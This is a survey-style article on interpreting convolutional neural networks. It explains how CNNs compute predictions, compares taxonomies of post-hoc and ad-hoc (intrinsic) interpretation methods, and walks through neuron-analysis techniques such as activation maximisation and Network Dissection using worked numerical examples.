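# Post-hoc and ad-hoc interpretation of convolutional neural networks: a taxonomy of methods

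## How a convolutional network classifies an image, and what interpreting it means

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that turns an image into a score for each label it can assign, by passing small grids of numbers called filters over the image in many successive layers. A training procedure, not an engineer, sets those numbers by adjusting them on labelled examples until the scores are mostly right. CNNs recognised printed and handwritten characters in the 1990s, and they spread to most of computer vision after one beat all earlier methods in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. Interpreting a CNN means explaining truthfully, in terms people can follow, what it computes. Researchers commonly divide interpretation methods into post-hoc methods, which analyse a network after training, and ante-hoc methods, which make the network itself readable through its architecture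 or training. Ante-hoc methods are also called intrinsic or self-interpretable and, more rarely, "ad-hoc", which here does not mean "improvised".

### One prediction, step by step

A colour photograph reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. The simplest example of convolution uses a single grid and a filter of 3 × 3 weights. The network places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the nine products. It then shifts the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation, until the filter has covered the whole image. The sums, arranged by filter position, form a new grid called the filter's feature map. If the filter's left column holds −1, its middle column 0 and its right column 1, the sum is positive where the image changes from dark to bright from left to right, negative where it changes from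 bright to dark, and zero where the brightness is uniform. The network uses the same nine weights at every position, so an edge produces the same value wherever it lies.

A layer has many filters, and each produces its own map. Each filter in the next layer applies a separate slice of weights to every one of those maps and adds the results together. Each map is a channel, which researchers also call a unit, a filter or a neuron.

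After the convolution, the network applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative value with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the example, this removes bright-to-dark edges from the map, so another filter has to detect them. Without a step like this, adding layers would be pointless, because a chain of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

Feature maps shrink as the layers go on. A layer can move its filter two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), or it can pool, which means replacing each small window of a map with its maximum or its mean. For an input *i* pixels wide, a filter *k* wide, a stride *s* and a border of *p* zeros on each side, Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the output width as

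$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

ResNet-50 is a convenient example because it appears throughout this literature. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as one of a family of networks in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, so the block only has to learn a correction. ResNet-50's first layer slides 64 filters, each 7 pixels wide, over a 224 × 224 image with a stride of 2. With a border of three zeros, the formula gives maps 112 pixels wide. Later layers reduce the width to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7, while the number of maps rises to 2,048. Each cell of a final map corresponds to a 32 × 32 block of pixels, but pixels from a much wider area can influence it.

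The last part of the network, the head, turns these maps into class scores. In older CNNs it consisted of several dense layers with a great many weights. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed global average pooling instead: replace each feature map with the mean of its values. ResNet-50 does this and comes down to 2,048 numbers, which measure how strongly each feature is present in the image but not where. A linear head then computes one weighted sum per class. That sum is the class's logit,

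$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, a_k,$$

where $a_k$ is the pooled value of map *k* and $w_k^c$ the weight that class *c* gives it. Most heads also add a constant for each class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, set it to zero because it has next to no effect on accuracy, and the example below leaves it out too.

Imagine a network whose last layer has just two feature maps, A1 and A2, of 2 × 2 cells each.

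| Map | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean | Weight for "bird" | Part of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The logit for "bird" is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 1.5. The first unit raises the logit by 2, and the second lowers it by 0.5.

Softmax, the final step, turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum over all classes, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. If "bird" has a logit of 1.5 and the only other class has a logit of 0, the probability of "bird" is $e^{1.5}/(e^{1.5}+e^{0})$, or about 0.82. If the other logit rises to 1.5, the probability of "bird" drops to one half, although the evidence for a bird has not changed. It therefore matters whether a method explains the logit or the probability.

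### The data, and where CNNs stand in 2026

Two datasets, ImageNet and CUB-200, recur in experiments on interpretation. The usual version of ImageNet has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals. CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species, many of which differ only in details such as beak shape or wing colour.

The main alternative to the CNN is the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them at every layer. Vision transformers "now dominate computer vision", according to *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), but their lead in plain classification is narrow. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares networks trained on ImageNet alone. The CNN ConvNeXt-L reaches 85.5% accuracy, while the paper's own transformer reaches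 86.0% with about 50% more parameters and nearly twice the computation. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) found that CNNs trained on far more data equalled the reported results of transformers at a similar computing budget.

According to the review of earlier comparisons in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a study of leukaemia detection, CNNs still have an advantage over transformers on small medical datasets because transformers need more examples to learn what convolution has built in. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that CNNs and transformers are both commonly used on cameras and other small devices.

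Findings about how to interpret CNNs do not automatically hold for transformers. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods for scoring the parts of an image on eight networks, including both CNNs and transformers, and found that a ranking of the methods established on CNNs does not reliably apply to transformers.

### Why a full list of weights explains so little

Anyone who has the file of a trained CNN can read every number in it and rerun every multiplication. Yet *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) starts from the observation that nobody can explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at the weights, even though fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that learns to recognise objects.

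Convolutional networks are hard to interpret partly because they are so large. ResNet-18, one of the smaller networks in common use, has 11.7 million parameters, and AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, has 61.1 million, according to *MAPS* (2026), a paper on a dataset for probing vision models. The head of ResNet-50 alone has more than two million weights, and its sum for each class has 2,048 terms, compared with two in the small example.

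Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a trained network can be reduced to a compact description. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but no one has found a short list of rules for Go. They think object recognition is more like Go, because most of what such a network contains comes from a world full of arbitrary detail. When they wrote, researchers had not readily managed to compress ImageNet networks below about 100,000 free parameters, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions. This argument assumes that understanding a network requires a compact description of the whole. Even if no such description exists, one can still look for short, true statements about one unit or one decision, and most interpretation methods aim for these. Lillicrap and Kording also allow that researchers may one day find a useful intermediate language.

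The numbers also have no assigned meanings. He and colleagues trained their networks for up to 600,000 steps on batches of 256 images, or about 120 passes through ImageNet. Each step compares the network's output with the correct labels and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The labels specify only the output, so nothing in the procedure ties an inner unit to "beak" or "striped", or requires a property people have a word for to be represented by a single unit.

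A single filter often does not correspond to a single concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, point out that a layer usually has far fewer filters than there are things worth recognising in a scene. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 filters, while the image collection they used has labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to whole scenes. For each concept, they trained a small classifier on the filters' outputs and varied how many filters it could use. For most kinds of concept, accuracy levelled off only at around 50 filters, though about 15 were nearly enough for scenes. The experiment measures what a classifier can extract from the filters, which is not quite the same as what the network's own head uses, but it does rule out a simple scheme with one filter per concept. A single unit can also respond to unrelated concepts. One near the end of ResNet-50 responds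 strongly to both lipsticks and wild boars, an example that *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) takes from Dreyer and colleagues (2024).

### What people want to know

Requests to "explain the network" cover several questions, and even the two-map example gives each a different answer.

A local explanation covers a single prediction and says why this image got this label. For the head, this takes only arithmetic, since A1 added 2 to the logit and A2 subtracted 0.5. Tracing those amounts back to the photograph takes more work and usually produces a saliency map, an image-shaped map that scores each pixel or region for its part in the prediction. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that researchers have never agreed on which user question such a map answers. "Why a bird?" and "why a sparrow and not a finch?" call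 for different maps, since feathers help identify a bird but hardly help distinguish a sparrow from a finch.

What a given unit detects is a different question. To answer it, an investigator has to collect many images that make A1 large and work out what they have in common, because one photograph is not enough. Even if the answer is something like "curved beaks", the unit might also respond to hooks and thorns.

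A global explanation describes the network's behaviour as a whole. For the head of the small network, the logit is twice the first pooled value minus the second for every possible image. This description is exact, but it doesn't explain what in an image makes either value large. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao et al., 2025) adds a level between local and global, the semi-local explanation, which covers one class. A doctor with an X-ray wants reasons for one patient's result, while a zoologist monitoring a nature reserve wants to know which features the network relies on for a species in general.

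Lastly, one can ask why training produced the weights 2 and −1, and why they work on new photographs. Fong and Vedaldi separate this from their own question of what a trained network has learned. An answer would deal with the data, the training procedure and the network's capacity, and might not mention any individual image or unit.

Authors use these terms differently, so the terms alone don't show which question an author has in mind. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, use "interpretation" for translating an abstract concept, such as a class, into something a person can look at, and "explanation" for the features that contributed to one decision. Wan and colleagues treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms and observe that most work in the field does the same.

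### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation can convince everyone who reads it and still be wrong about the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model actually reaches its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. The paper is about language processing, but the two terms have become useful well beyond that field. Suppose the 4 in map A1 comes from a branch, and the bird is in another corner of the photograph. A saliency map that highlights the beak would look right to most viewers but would be false. One that highlights the branch would be more valuable, even though it would look like a malfunction, because it would show that the network uses branches to recognise birds.

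Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome.

They conclude from this that people's opinions of an explanation should never be used to test its faithfulness. Anyone able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Explanations can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. For example, a text classifier's explanations might highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations, distrust the others and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*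 (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, states the corresponding standard for saliency maps, which is that a map should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. Looking at a map cannot establish that it meets this standard.

How much an explanation has to get right depends on what it claims. Montavon and colleagues want only a functional understanding, which describes how outputs depend on inputs but not the network's inner workings. A functional claim, such as "covering the beak lowers the logit by 1", can be true even when the units responsible are unknown. The stronger claim that A1 is the beak detector needs evidence from inside the network.

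Complete faithfulness may be out of reach. An explanation simpler than the model leaves information out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect the two to disagree on some inputs, which a determined critic will always find. They propose that researchers instead measure how faithful an explanation is, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input. The one-line formula for the head of the two-map network is completely faithful because it is the whole computation, but any account of the layers beneath a real head that a person can read has to leave out nearly all of their millions of weights.

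## The division into post-hoc and ad-hoc methods

Computing a saliency map for a trained ResNet-50 is post-hoc because it happens after training and doesn't change the network's predictions. Adding a layer that compares each photograph with stored examples, and training the network with that layer, is ad-hoc because it makes the network itself easier to interpret.

The name "ad-hoc" is unfortunate because it suggests improvisation, while the networks it describes are designed from the start to be readable. *Ad hoc* is Latin for "for this", and *post hoc* means "after this", so "ante-hoc", meaning "before this", would be the more natural counterpart to "post-hoc".

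### How the terms arose

The division predates the term "ad-hoc". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished transparency, or how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, or what else one can learn from it. He described three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For example, one can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks. The head of the two-map "bird" network is simulatable because it takes only two multiplications and an addition. It is decomposable only if maps A1 and A2 represent something people recognise.

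Transparency in this sense is a property of a finished model, regardless of how it was made, so it is not quite what "ad-hoc" means. Lipton denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable, because a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also warned that his division is not absolute, since some post-hoc analyses try to find out what individual parameters do, which he counts as an aim of transparency. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still applies his three levels to models it calls intrinsically interpretable, such as decision trees of limited depth.

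Montavon and colleagues distinguished post-hoc interpretability from building interpretability into the model's structure. In the post-hoc approach, the researcher starts from a trained model and tries to express its predictions in readable terms, such as the input variables. A year later Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, called the two approaches "post-hoc" and "intrinsic" and separated them by when a model becomes interpretable.

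The term "ad-hoc" comes from Fan, Xiong and Wang (2020), in *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*. The first version of the paper described post-hoc work as explaining existing models and ad-hoc work as constructing new ones, but it sorted its 145 papers under three headings: understanding models, understanding training and constructing interpretable models. The revised version made "post-hoc interpretability analysis" and "ad-hoc interpretable modeling" the top-level categories. Fan and colleagues credit Du's survey with the same pair of terms, but that survey uses "intrinsic" instead of "ad-hoc".

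The two surveys also disagree about which methods belong on each side. One technique fits a decision tree to a network's outputs so that people can read the tree instead. Du and colleagues classify the result as intrinsic because the tree is itself a readable model. Fan and colleagues call it a proxy and classify it as post-hoc because the network it explains does not change.

Surveys in neighbouring fields use other terms for ad-hoc methods. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) and *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) use "intrinsic", while *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses "in-built".

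### Fan and colleagues' nine classes

The revised scheme has seven post-hoc classes and two ad-hoc ones.

| Side | Class | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | Feature analysis | A trained network and a unit or layer of interest | Images that excite the unit, images rebuilt from feature maps, or a score for how well the unit matches a concept |
| Post-hoc | Model inspection | A trained network with its training data, its errors or examples of a concept | Influential training images, groups of similar errors, important routes through the network |
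| Post-hoc | Saliency | A trained network and one image | A score for each pixel or region |
| Post-hoc | Proxy | A trained network and its outputs on many inputs | A decision tree, a set of rules or a linear model |
| Post-hoc | Mathematical or physical analysis | The network's equations, usually simplified | A theorem, or a correspondence with a known theory |
| Post-hoc | Explaining by case | A trained network, one image and a collection of others | Similar images, or a changed image with a different label |
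| Post-hoc | Explaining by text | Image features and a language model | A sentence about the image |
| Ad-hoc | Interpretable representation | Training data and an extra term in the loss, the error that training reduces | A network whose features are, for instance, sparse or separate from one another |
| Ad-hoc | Model renovation | A network design with a more readable component | A network with, for instance, a new activation function, layer or modular structure |

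Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the classes overlap. They give the example of LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input. They classify it as a proxy method, but its result can also serve as a saliency map. Some placements are harder to defend. ProtoPNet is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of the photograph with learned prototypes. Fan and colleagues list it under explaining by case, and therefore as post-hoc, although its designers built the comparison into the network.

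Model inspection is the most varied class. A method by Bansal and colleagues looks for patterns in a network's errors. People label each misclassified image with yes-or-no attributes, and a clustering procedure groups the images by type of failure. The system can then warn users not to trust a prediction on a similar image. Another method attaches a gate to each channel and searches for the smallest set of open gates that keeps the output for one image close to the original. The open gates mark a route through the network. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, doubt that such a route is an explanation, since nobody has yet said what its channels mean.

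### Which training images pushed the prediction

Influence functions, which Fan and colleagues also place under model inspection, trace a prediction back to the training data. The direct approach would be to remove one training image, retrain the network and see how the prediction changes. For ImageNet that would take 1.28 million training runs. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted a tool from statistics that estimates the effect without retraining. The calculation first estimates how the trained weights would shift if one training image *z* counted slightly more, and then how that shift would change the loss on a test image. In its standard form,

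$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss on one image and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how that loss curves around the trained weights. A negative value means that giving *z* more weight would reduce the error on the test image, so *z* was helpful. A positive value marks a harmful image. To estimate the effect of removing *z* from a training set of *n* images, one multiplies by −1/*n*.

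A model with a single weight shows how rough the estimate can be. Suppose the model always predicts the value of its weight. Training it on the values 1, 2 and 6 with squared error sets the weight to their mean, 3. The first half of the calculation predicts that removing the 6 would shift the weight by (3 − 6)/3 = −1, to 2. Retraining without the 6 gives 1.5. The estimated shift is in the right direction but too small, because removing one of three examples is not a small change.

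In a large dataset each image counts for much less, which helps, but CNNs bring other difficulties. The formula assumes that training has stopped at the bottom of a bowl-shaped valley in the loss, and a deep network's loss has no such simple shape. For ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million weights, $H$ would have about 137 trillion entries, so any practical calculation has to approximate its inverse as well. Fan and colleagues' demonstration uses a much smaller network, similar to the early digit-reading CNN LeNet-5, and picks out two training images as harmful to a test image with the same label. Such images are worth checking by hand, since influence functions can help find wrong labels and outliers. Influence functions don't show which part of the test image mattered.

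Zhang and colleagues describe a related method, developed by Yeh and colleagues, for assigning credit to training images. It rewrites a logit as a weighted sum over the training images, using their activations in the layer just before the logits. The sign of an image's coefficient shows whether resemblance to that image raises or lowers the logit.

### Similar images and changed images

A simpler kind of explanation shows the user stored images that the network represents similarly to the new image. Lipton traces the idea to Caruana and colleagues (1999). One runs the new image through the network, records the activations of a hidden layer and finds the stored images with the closest activations. In the two-map network, the bird photograph has pooled values of 1 and 0.5, so an image with values of 1.1 and 0.4 would be a near neighbour. Wallace and colleagues turned this into a score by calculating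 the percentage of the nearest neighbours that belong to the expected class. A low percentage suggests that the data give the prediction little support.

The neighbours do not show which features the network used to match them. If A1 responds to branches, the closest images will be birds on branches, and a viewer will probably conclude that the network has recognised the birds. Fan and colleagues regard the method as more of a sanity check than a general interpretation, because a handful of cases reveals little about how the network works internally.

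Counterfactual explanations use an image that does not exist. They describe the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different label. For an image *x*, a network *f* and a desired output *y′*, Wachter and colleagues search for the image *x′* that minimises

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term pushes the output towards *y′*, the second keeps *x′* close to *x*, and λ sets the balance between them. The distance *d* is the sum of the absolute changes to all the inputs. In the head of the two-map network, for example, "bird" has a logit of 1.5 and the other class a logit of 0, so the label changes once the bird logit falls below 0. Lowering the pooled value of A1 by 0.75 brings the bird logit to 0, whereas the pooled value of A2 would have to rise by 1.5. The closer counterfactual is therefore "if A1 had averaged less than 0.25, this would not have been a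 bird".

In a CNN, the search for the closest counterfactual changes an image's pixels. The same search produces adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but the network changes its answer. The closest counterfactual may therefore look identical to the original photograph, in which case it is accurate about the network but doesn't help the reader understand it.

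Goyal and colleagues avoid this by working with two real photographs of different classes. Their method looks for a region in each photograph such that pasting the second region over the first changes the first photograph's label. The result might show that the network would have labelled a bird as a different species if it had a different beak. Kanamori and colleagues instead require the changed input to follow the distribution of real data. Both restrictions make the answer easier to read, but the change is no longer the smallest that would have worked.

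### Explanations in words

A text explanation usually needs a second model that turns the classifier's features into a sentence. Fan and colleagues describe a captioning system by Karpathy and Fei-Fei that combines a CNN with a recurrent network, a type of network that processes words in sequence. The two networks turn image fragments and words into vectors in a shared space. For an image *I* and a sentence *T*, the match is

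$$S_{IT} = \sum_{t} \max_{i} \, v_i^\top s_t,$$

where $v_i$ is the vector of an image fragment and $s_t$ that of a word. Each word contributes the score of its best-matching fragment, so the system can connect the word "beak" with a particular region. Other captioning systems use attention, a set of weights that determines how much each region contributes to the next word, and display the weights as a map. Jain and Wallace (2019) objected that attention weights did not correlate with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights left predictions the same.

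A fluent explanation can also misdescribe the model it is meant to explain. Lipton discusses a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chooses actions and a second explains the first model's strategy in words. The second model was trained on explanations by human players, so it was rewarded for matching those explanations, not for describing the first model correctly. Captions written by people cause the same problem in image recognition, because a network trained on them learns to mention a bird's beak whenever people would, even if the classifier relied on the branch.

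Gale and colleagues trained a system to describe hip features in X-rays using terms that a radiologist had standardised. Doctors preferred its sentences to saliency maps, which is good evidence that the explanations are plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful to the model. Text explanations also apply to fewer models than the other post-hoc methods, since they need a language component that most image classifiers lack.

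### Other ways to divide the field

Zhang and colleagues distinguish passive methods, which start from a trained network, from active methods, which require a change to the architecture or the training process. Their survey also classifies methods along two other dimensions. One is the form of the explanation, ranked from least to most explicit: examples, scores for input features, the meaning of hidden units, and logical rules. The other is the scope of the explanation, from local to global. Zhang and colleagues classify ProtoPNet as active, whereas Fan and colleagues classify it as post-hoc. Fan and colleagues place counterfactual images under explaining by case, but Zhang and colleagues place them under rules because they support statements of the form "it would be class B if this region were different". Zhang and colleagues do not cover mathematical theory, which Fan and colleagues treat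 as a separate class. Their overview lists eight active methods and several dozen passive ones, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers have neglected active methods.

A scheme made specifically for CNNs comes from Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023), in *FICNN*. They separate model interpretation, which finds out what a network has learned, from model explanation, which justifies one prediction, and their framework covers only the former. A saliency map for a single photograph is therefore outside it. They describe each remaining method by six factors, of which the first is whether the method is post-hoc or interpretable by design. The others are

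- whether the method works class by class,
- whether its output corresponds to concepts people can name,
- how much labelling it needs,
- how much of the network it covers, and
- whether it delivers numbers, heatmaps, example images or something else.

These factors show practical differences that the division into post-hoc and ad-hoc methods leaves out. For example, two post-hoc methods can require very different amounts of labeling work if one needs only class labels and the other needs people to outline every object in thousands of images.

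By 2025 the two-way split was one of several labels used to classify a method. Wan and colleagues call it the most widely accepted way to classify methods, but they tag each method on four dimensions instead of giving it one place in a tree. The first dimension, "intent", is the split itself. The second is the object of the explanation, from a single image to the whole model, and the third is its presentation, such as a heatmap or an example. The fourth, methodology, is whether a method observes correlations, intervenes in the model's design or simulates changed inputs. A method can carry several tags at once, which handles overlaps like that of LIME better than a tree does. The tags also depend on one another. For example, someone who wants a heatmap for one image from a finished network has already ruled out most techniques.

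Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithm a network has learned, can look like a third kind alongside post-hoc and ad-hoc methods. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines it by four properties of the explanations it seeks: they concern the network itself, refer to things really present in it, describe causes and mechanisms, and are falsifiable. The paper contrasts this with "classical" interpretability. It considers an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the outputs alone is not enough.

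Mechanistic and functional interpretation differ in aim, which is a separate question from timing. Reconstructing a trained CNN's algorithm is post-hoc work, and so is the work of Montavon and colleagues, who wanted only a functional understanding of how outputs depend on inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is therefore better understood as an ambitious kind of post-hoc interpretation than as a third category.

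### Three criteria for the division

The authors agree on most cases but give different reasons for putting a method on one side or the other.

| Source | Name for the post-hoc side | Name for the other side | Ground for the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Post-hoc explanation | Transparency | Whether people understand how the model works |
| Montavon and colleagues | Post-hoc interpretability | Interpretability in the model's structure | Whether the work starts from a trained model |
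| Du and colleagues | Post-hoc | Intrinsic | When the model becomes interpretable |
| Fan and colleagues | Post-hoc analysis | Ad-hoc modelling | Whether the model is existing or new |
| Zhang and colleagues | Passive | Active | Whether architecture or training has to change |
| Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas | Post-hoc | Interpretable by design | When designers add the means of interpretation |
| Wan and colleagues | Passive or post-hoc | Active or self-interpretable | Whether the model's own design supplies the explanation |

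These formulations use three criteria. One is timing. By this criterion, a method is post-hoc if it is applied after training. This is easy to check but tells us little about the explanation. For example, a decision tree fitted to a trained network is post-hoc, yet anyone who then uses the tree in place of the network has a model that is readable from the start.

Another criterion is whether the method changes the network, which one can test by comparing predictions with and without it. Calculating a saliency map leaves every logit unchanged, whereas training with a new layer or an extra loss term produces different weights and usually somewhat different predictions. This is the criterion that matters for accuracy. Du and colleagues observe that post-hoc methods preserve the original model's accuracy, while intrinsic methods may reduce it.

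The strictest criterion requires the network to compute its prediction through the explanation. Wan and colleagues come close to it when they write that active methods aim to produce interpretations and predictions simultaneously, but a network could output a label and a caption in the same pass without the caption affecting the label. A better test is to alter the explanation and see whether the prediction changes with it. In the head of the two-map network, the contributions of 2 and −0.5 explain the logit and also sum to it, so altering either one changes the logit. An ordinary CNN with global average pooling thus meets this criterion in its last step, though nobody designed it to be interpretable.

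A gradient saliency map computed on a finished network is post-hoc by all three criteria, and a network with a prototype layer is ad-hoc by all three. A training penalty that makes saliency maps tidier is ad-hoc by two of them, because it acts during training and changes the weights, but post-hoc by the third, because the network never uses the maps to reach its answer.

Only the criterion that the network computes its output through the explanation gives a reason to expect faithfulness, and only for the part of the computation that the explanation covers. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* notes that an intrinsic method can depend on a representation that is not interpretable. In a CNN with an interpretable head, that representation comes from the convolutional layers below, which may be as opaque as those of any other network. Researchers can still examine these layers with post-hoc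 methods, so both kinds of method can be applied to the same network.

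## Neuron analysis: finding what units and directions inside the network respond to

Researchers use neuron analysis to find out what makes a unit, such as A1 in the two-map "bird" network, respond. The simplest way is to look at the photographs that activate the unit most, called dataset examples. These can be ambiguous. If they all show birds on branches, for instance, the unit may be responding to the birds or to the branches.

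Some methods look for meaning in single units. Others look for it in directions, which are weighted combinations of units.

### Synthesising an image for a unit

Activation maximisation, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, constructs an image instead of searching for one. Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. It usually starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the unit's value, and repeats. This procedure is called gradient ascent. *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022) gives the goal as

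$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; f(x) - \lambda R(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the unit's activation, often the mean of its feature map, $R(x)$ is a penalty called a regulariser, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The vertical-edge filter with columns of −1, 0 and 1 shows one reason for the penalty. Without it, each step of gradient ascent darkens the left column and brightens the right one, and the process never converges because more contrast always gives a larger sum. If *R* is the sum of the squared pixel values, measured from mid-grey, the best image is the filter's weights divided by 2λ. With λ = 0.5, this is the filter itself, with a dark column, a grey one and a bright one.

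In deeper layers, the bigger problem is that the images look like noise, since plain gradient ascent does nothing to keep the colours of neighbouring pixels similar. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) lists remedies from earlier papers, including blurring the image, shifting it randomly between steps and penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. Nguyen and colleagues instead searched only among images that a separate generator network could produce. All these remedies make the images clearer but also add structure that does not come from the unit.

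For a class, the usual target is the logit rather than the class's probability. *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018) explains that an image can raise the probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes.

### Rebuilding an image from a layer

Inversion examines a whole layer and asks how much it retains about one photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, recorded a layer's output $\Phi_0$ for a photograph and then searched for an image that produces nearly the same output:

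$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2 + \lambda R(x).$$

The regulariser keeps pixel values within a natural range and penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. A mild penalty on these differences left spikes in the image when the network used pooling, and a stronger one removed the spikes but washed out the edges.

Many images can produce the same layer output, and the differences between them show what the layer has discarded. In the two-map network, any image with pooled values of 1 and 0.5 is a perfect reconstruction, wherever the bird is, because pooling discards position. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that several layers of a CNN similar to AlexNet keep photographically accurate information, and that deeper layers ignore more variation.

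Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct images from a classifier's internal representations. It recovered colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities. This doesn't show that the classifier relies on colour, because a layer can retain information that doesn't affect the label.

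### Matching units with labelled concepts

Someone still has to interpret a synthetic image. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step with Broden, the collection of concept-labelled images that Fong and Vedaldi also used. Most of its images have pixel-by-pixel outlines of each concept. Their method measures how well each unit would perform if used to outline a given concept.

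First, the method finds the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. It then enlarges each feature map to the size of the labelled image and marks the pixels above the threshold. The score for unit *k* and concept *c* is the overlap between the marked pixels $M_k$ and the labelled pixels $L_c$, divided by the area that the two cover together:

$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

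Suppose a unit is active at 40 pixels, the concept covers 50, and 15 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 40 + 50 − 15 = 75 pixels, so the score is 15/75 = 0.20. The real calculation adds up both counts over many images before dividing.

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its score exceeds 0.04, which is lenient. In the example, an overlap of 4 pixels would be enough, since 4/86 is about 0.047, even though nine-tenths of the active pixels would lie outside the concept. Scores are low partly because of the activation threshold. A unit active at 0.5% of pixels cannot score above 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of them. Bau and colleagues report that cut-offs other than 0.04 change the number of detectors but not how networks rank against one another.

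Crowd workers also judged whether each label described most of a unit's top image patches. For units that people could interpret in an AlexNet trained on scenes, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82% of the labels written by people. The method can only choose labels from Broden, which has few words for the simple patterns that early layers detect. For example, it labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

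Earlier work had suggested that a random combination of units is as easy to interpret as a single unit. Bau and colleagues then tested this by rotating the units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing each one with a random mixture of them all. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

The rotation doesn't affect what the network can compute. In the two-map network, one could replace the pooled values 1 and 0.5 with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. If the head's weights change from 2 and −1 to 1/√2 and 3/√2, the logit is still 1.5. The beak unit and the branch unit would each become a mixture of beak and branch, but every prediction would stay the same. Training therefore seems to favour having individual units represent recognisable concepts, although accuracy does not require it.

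### Units with several meanings

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. For example, one unit in ResNet-50 responds to both lipsticks and wild boars. According to *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), researchers can recognise a polysemantic unit when the dataset examples that activate it most fall into groups with nothing obvious in common.

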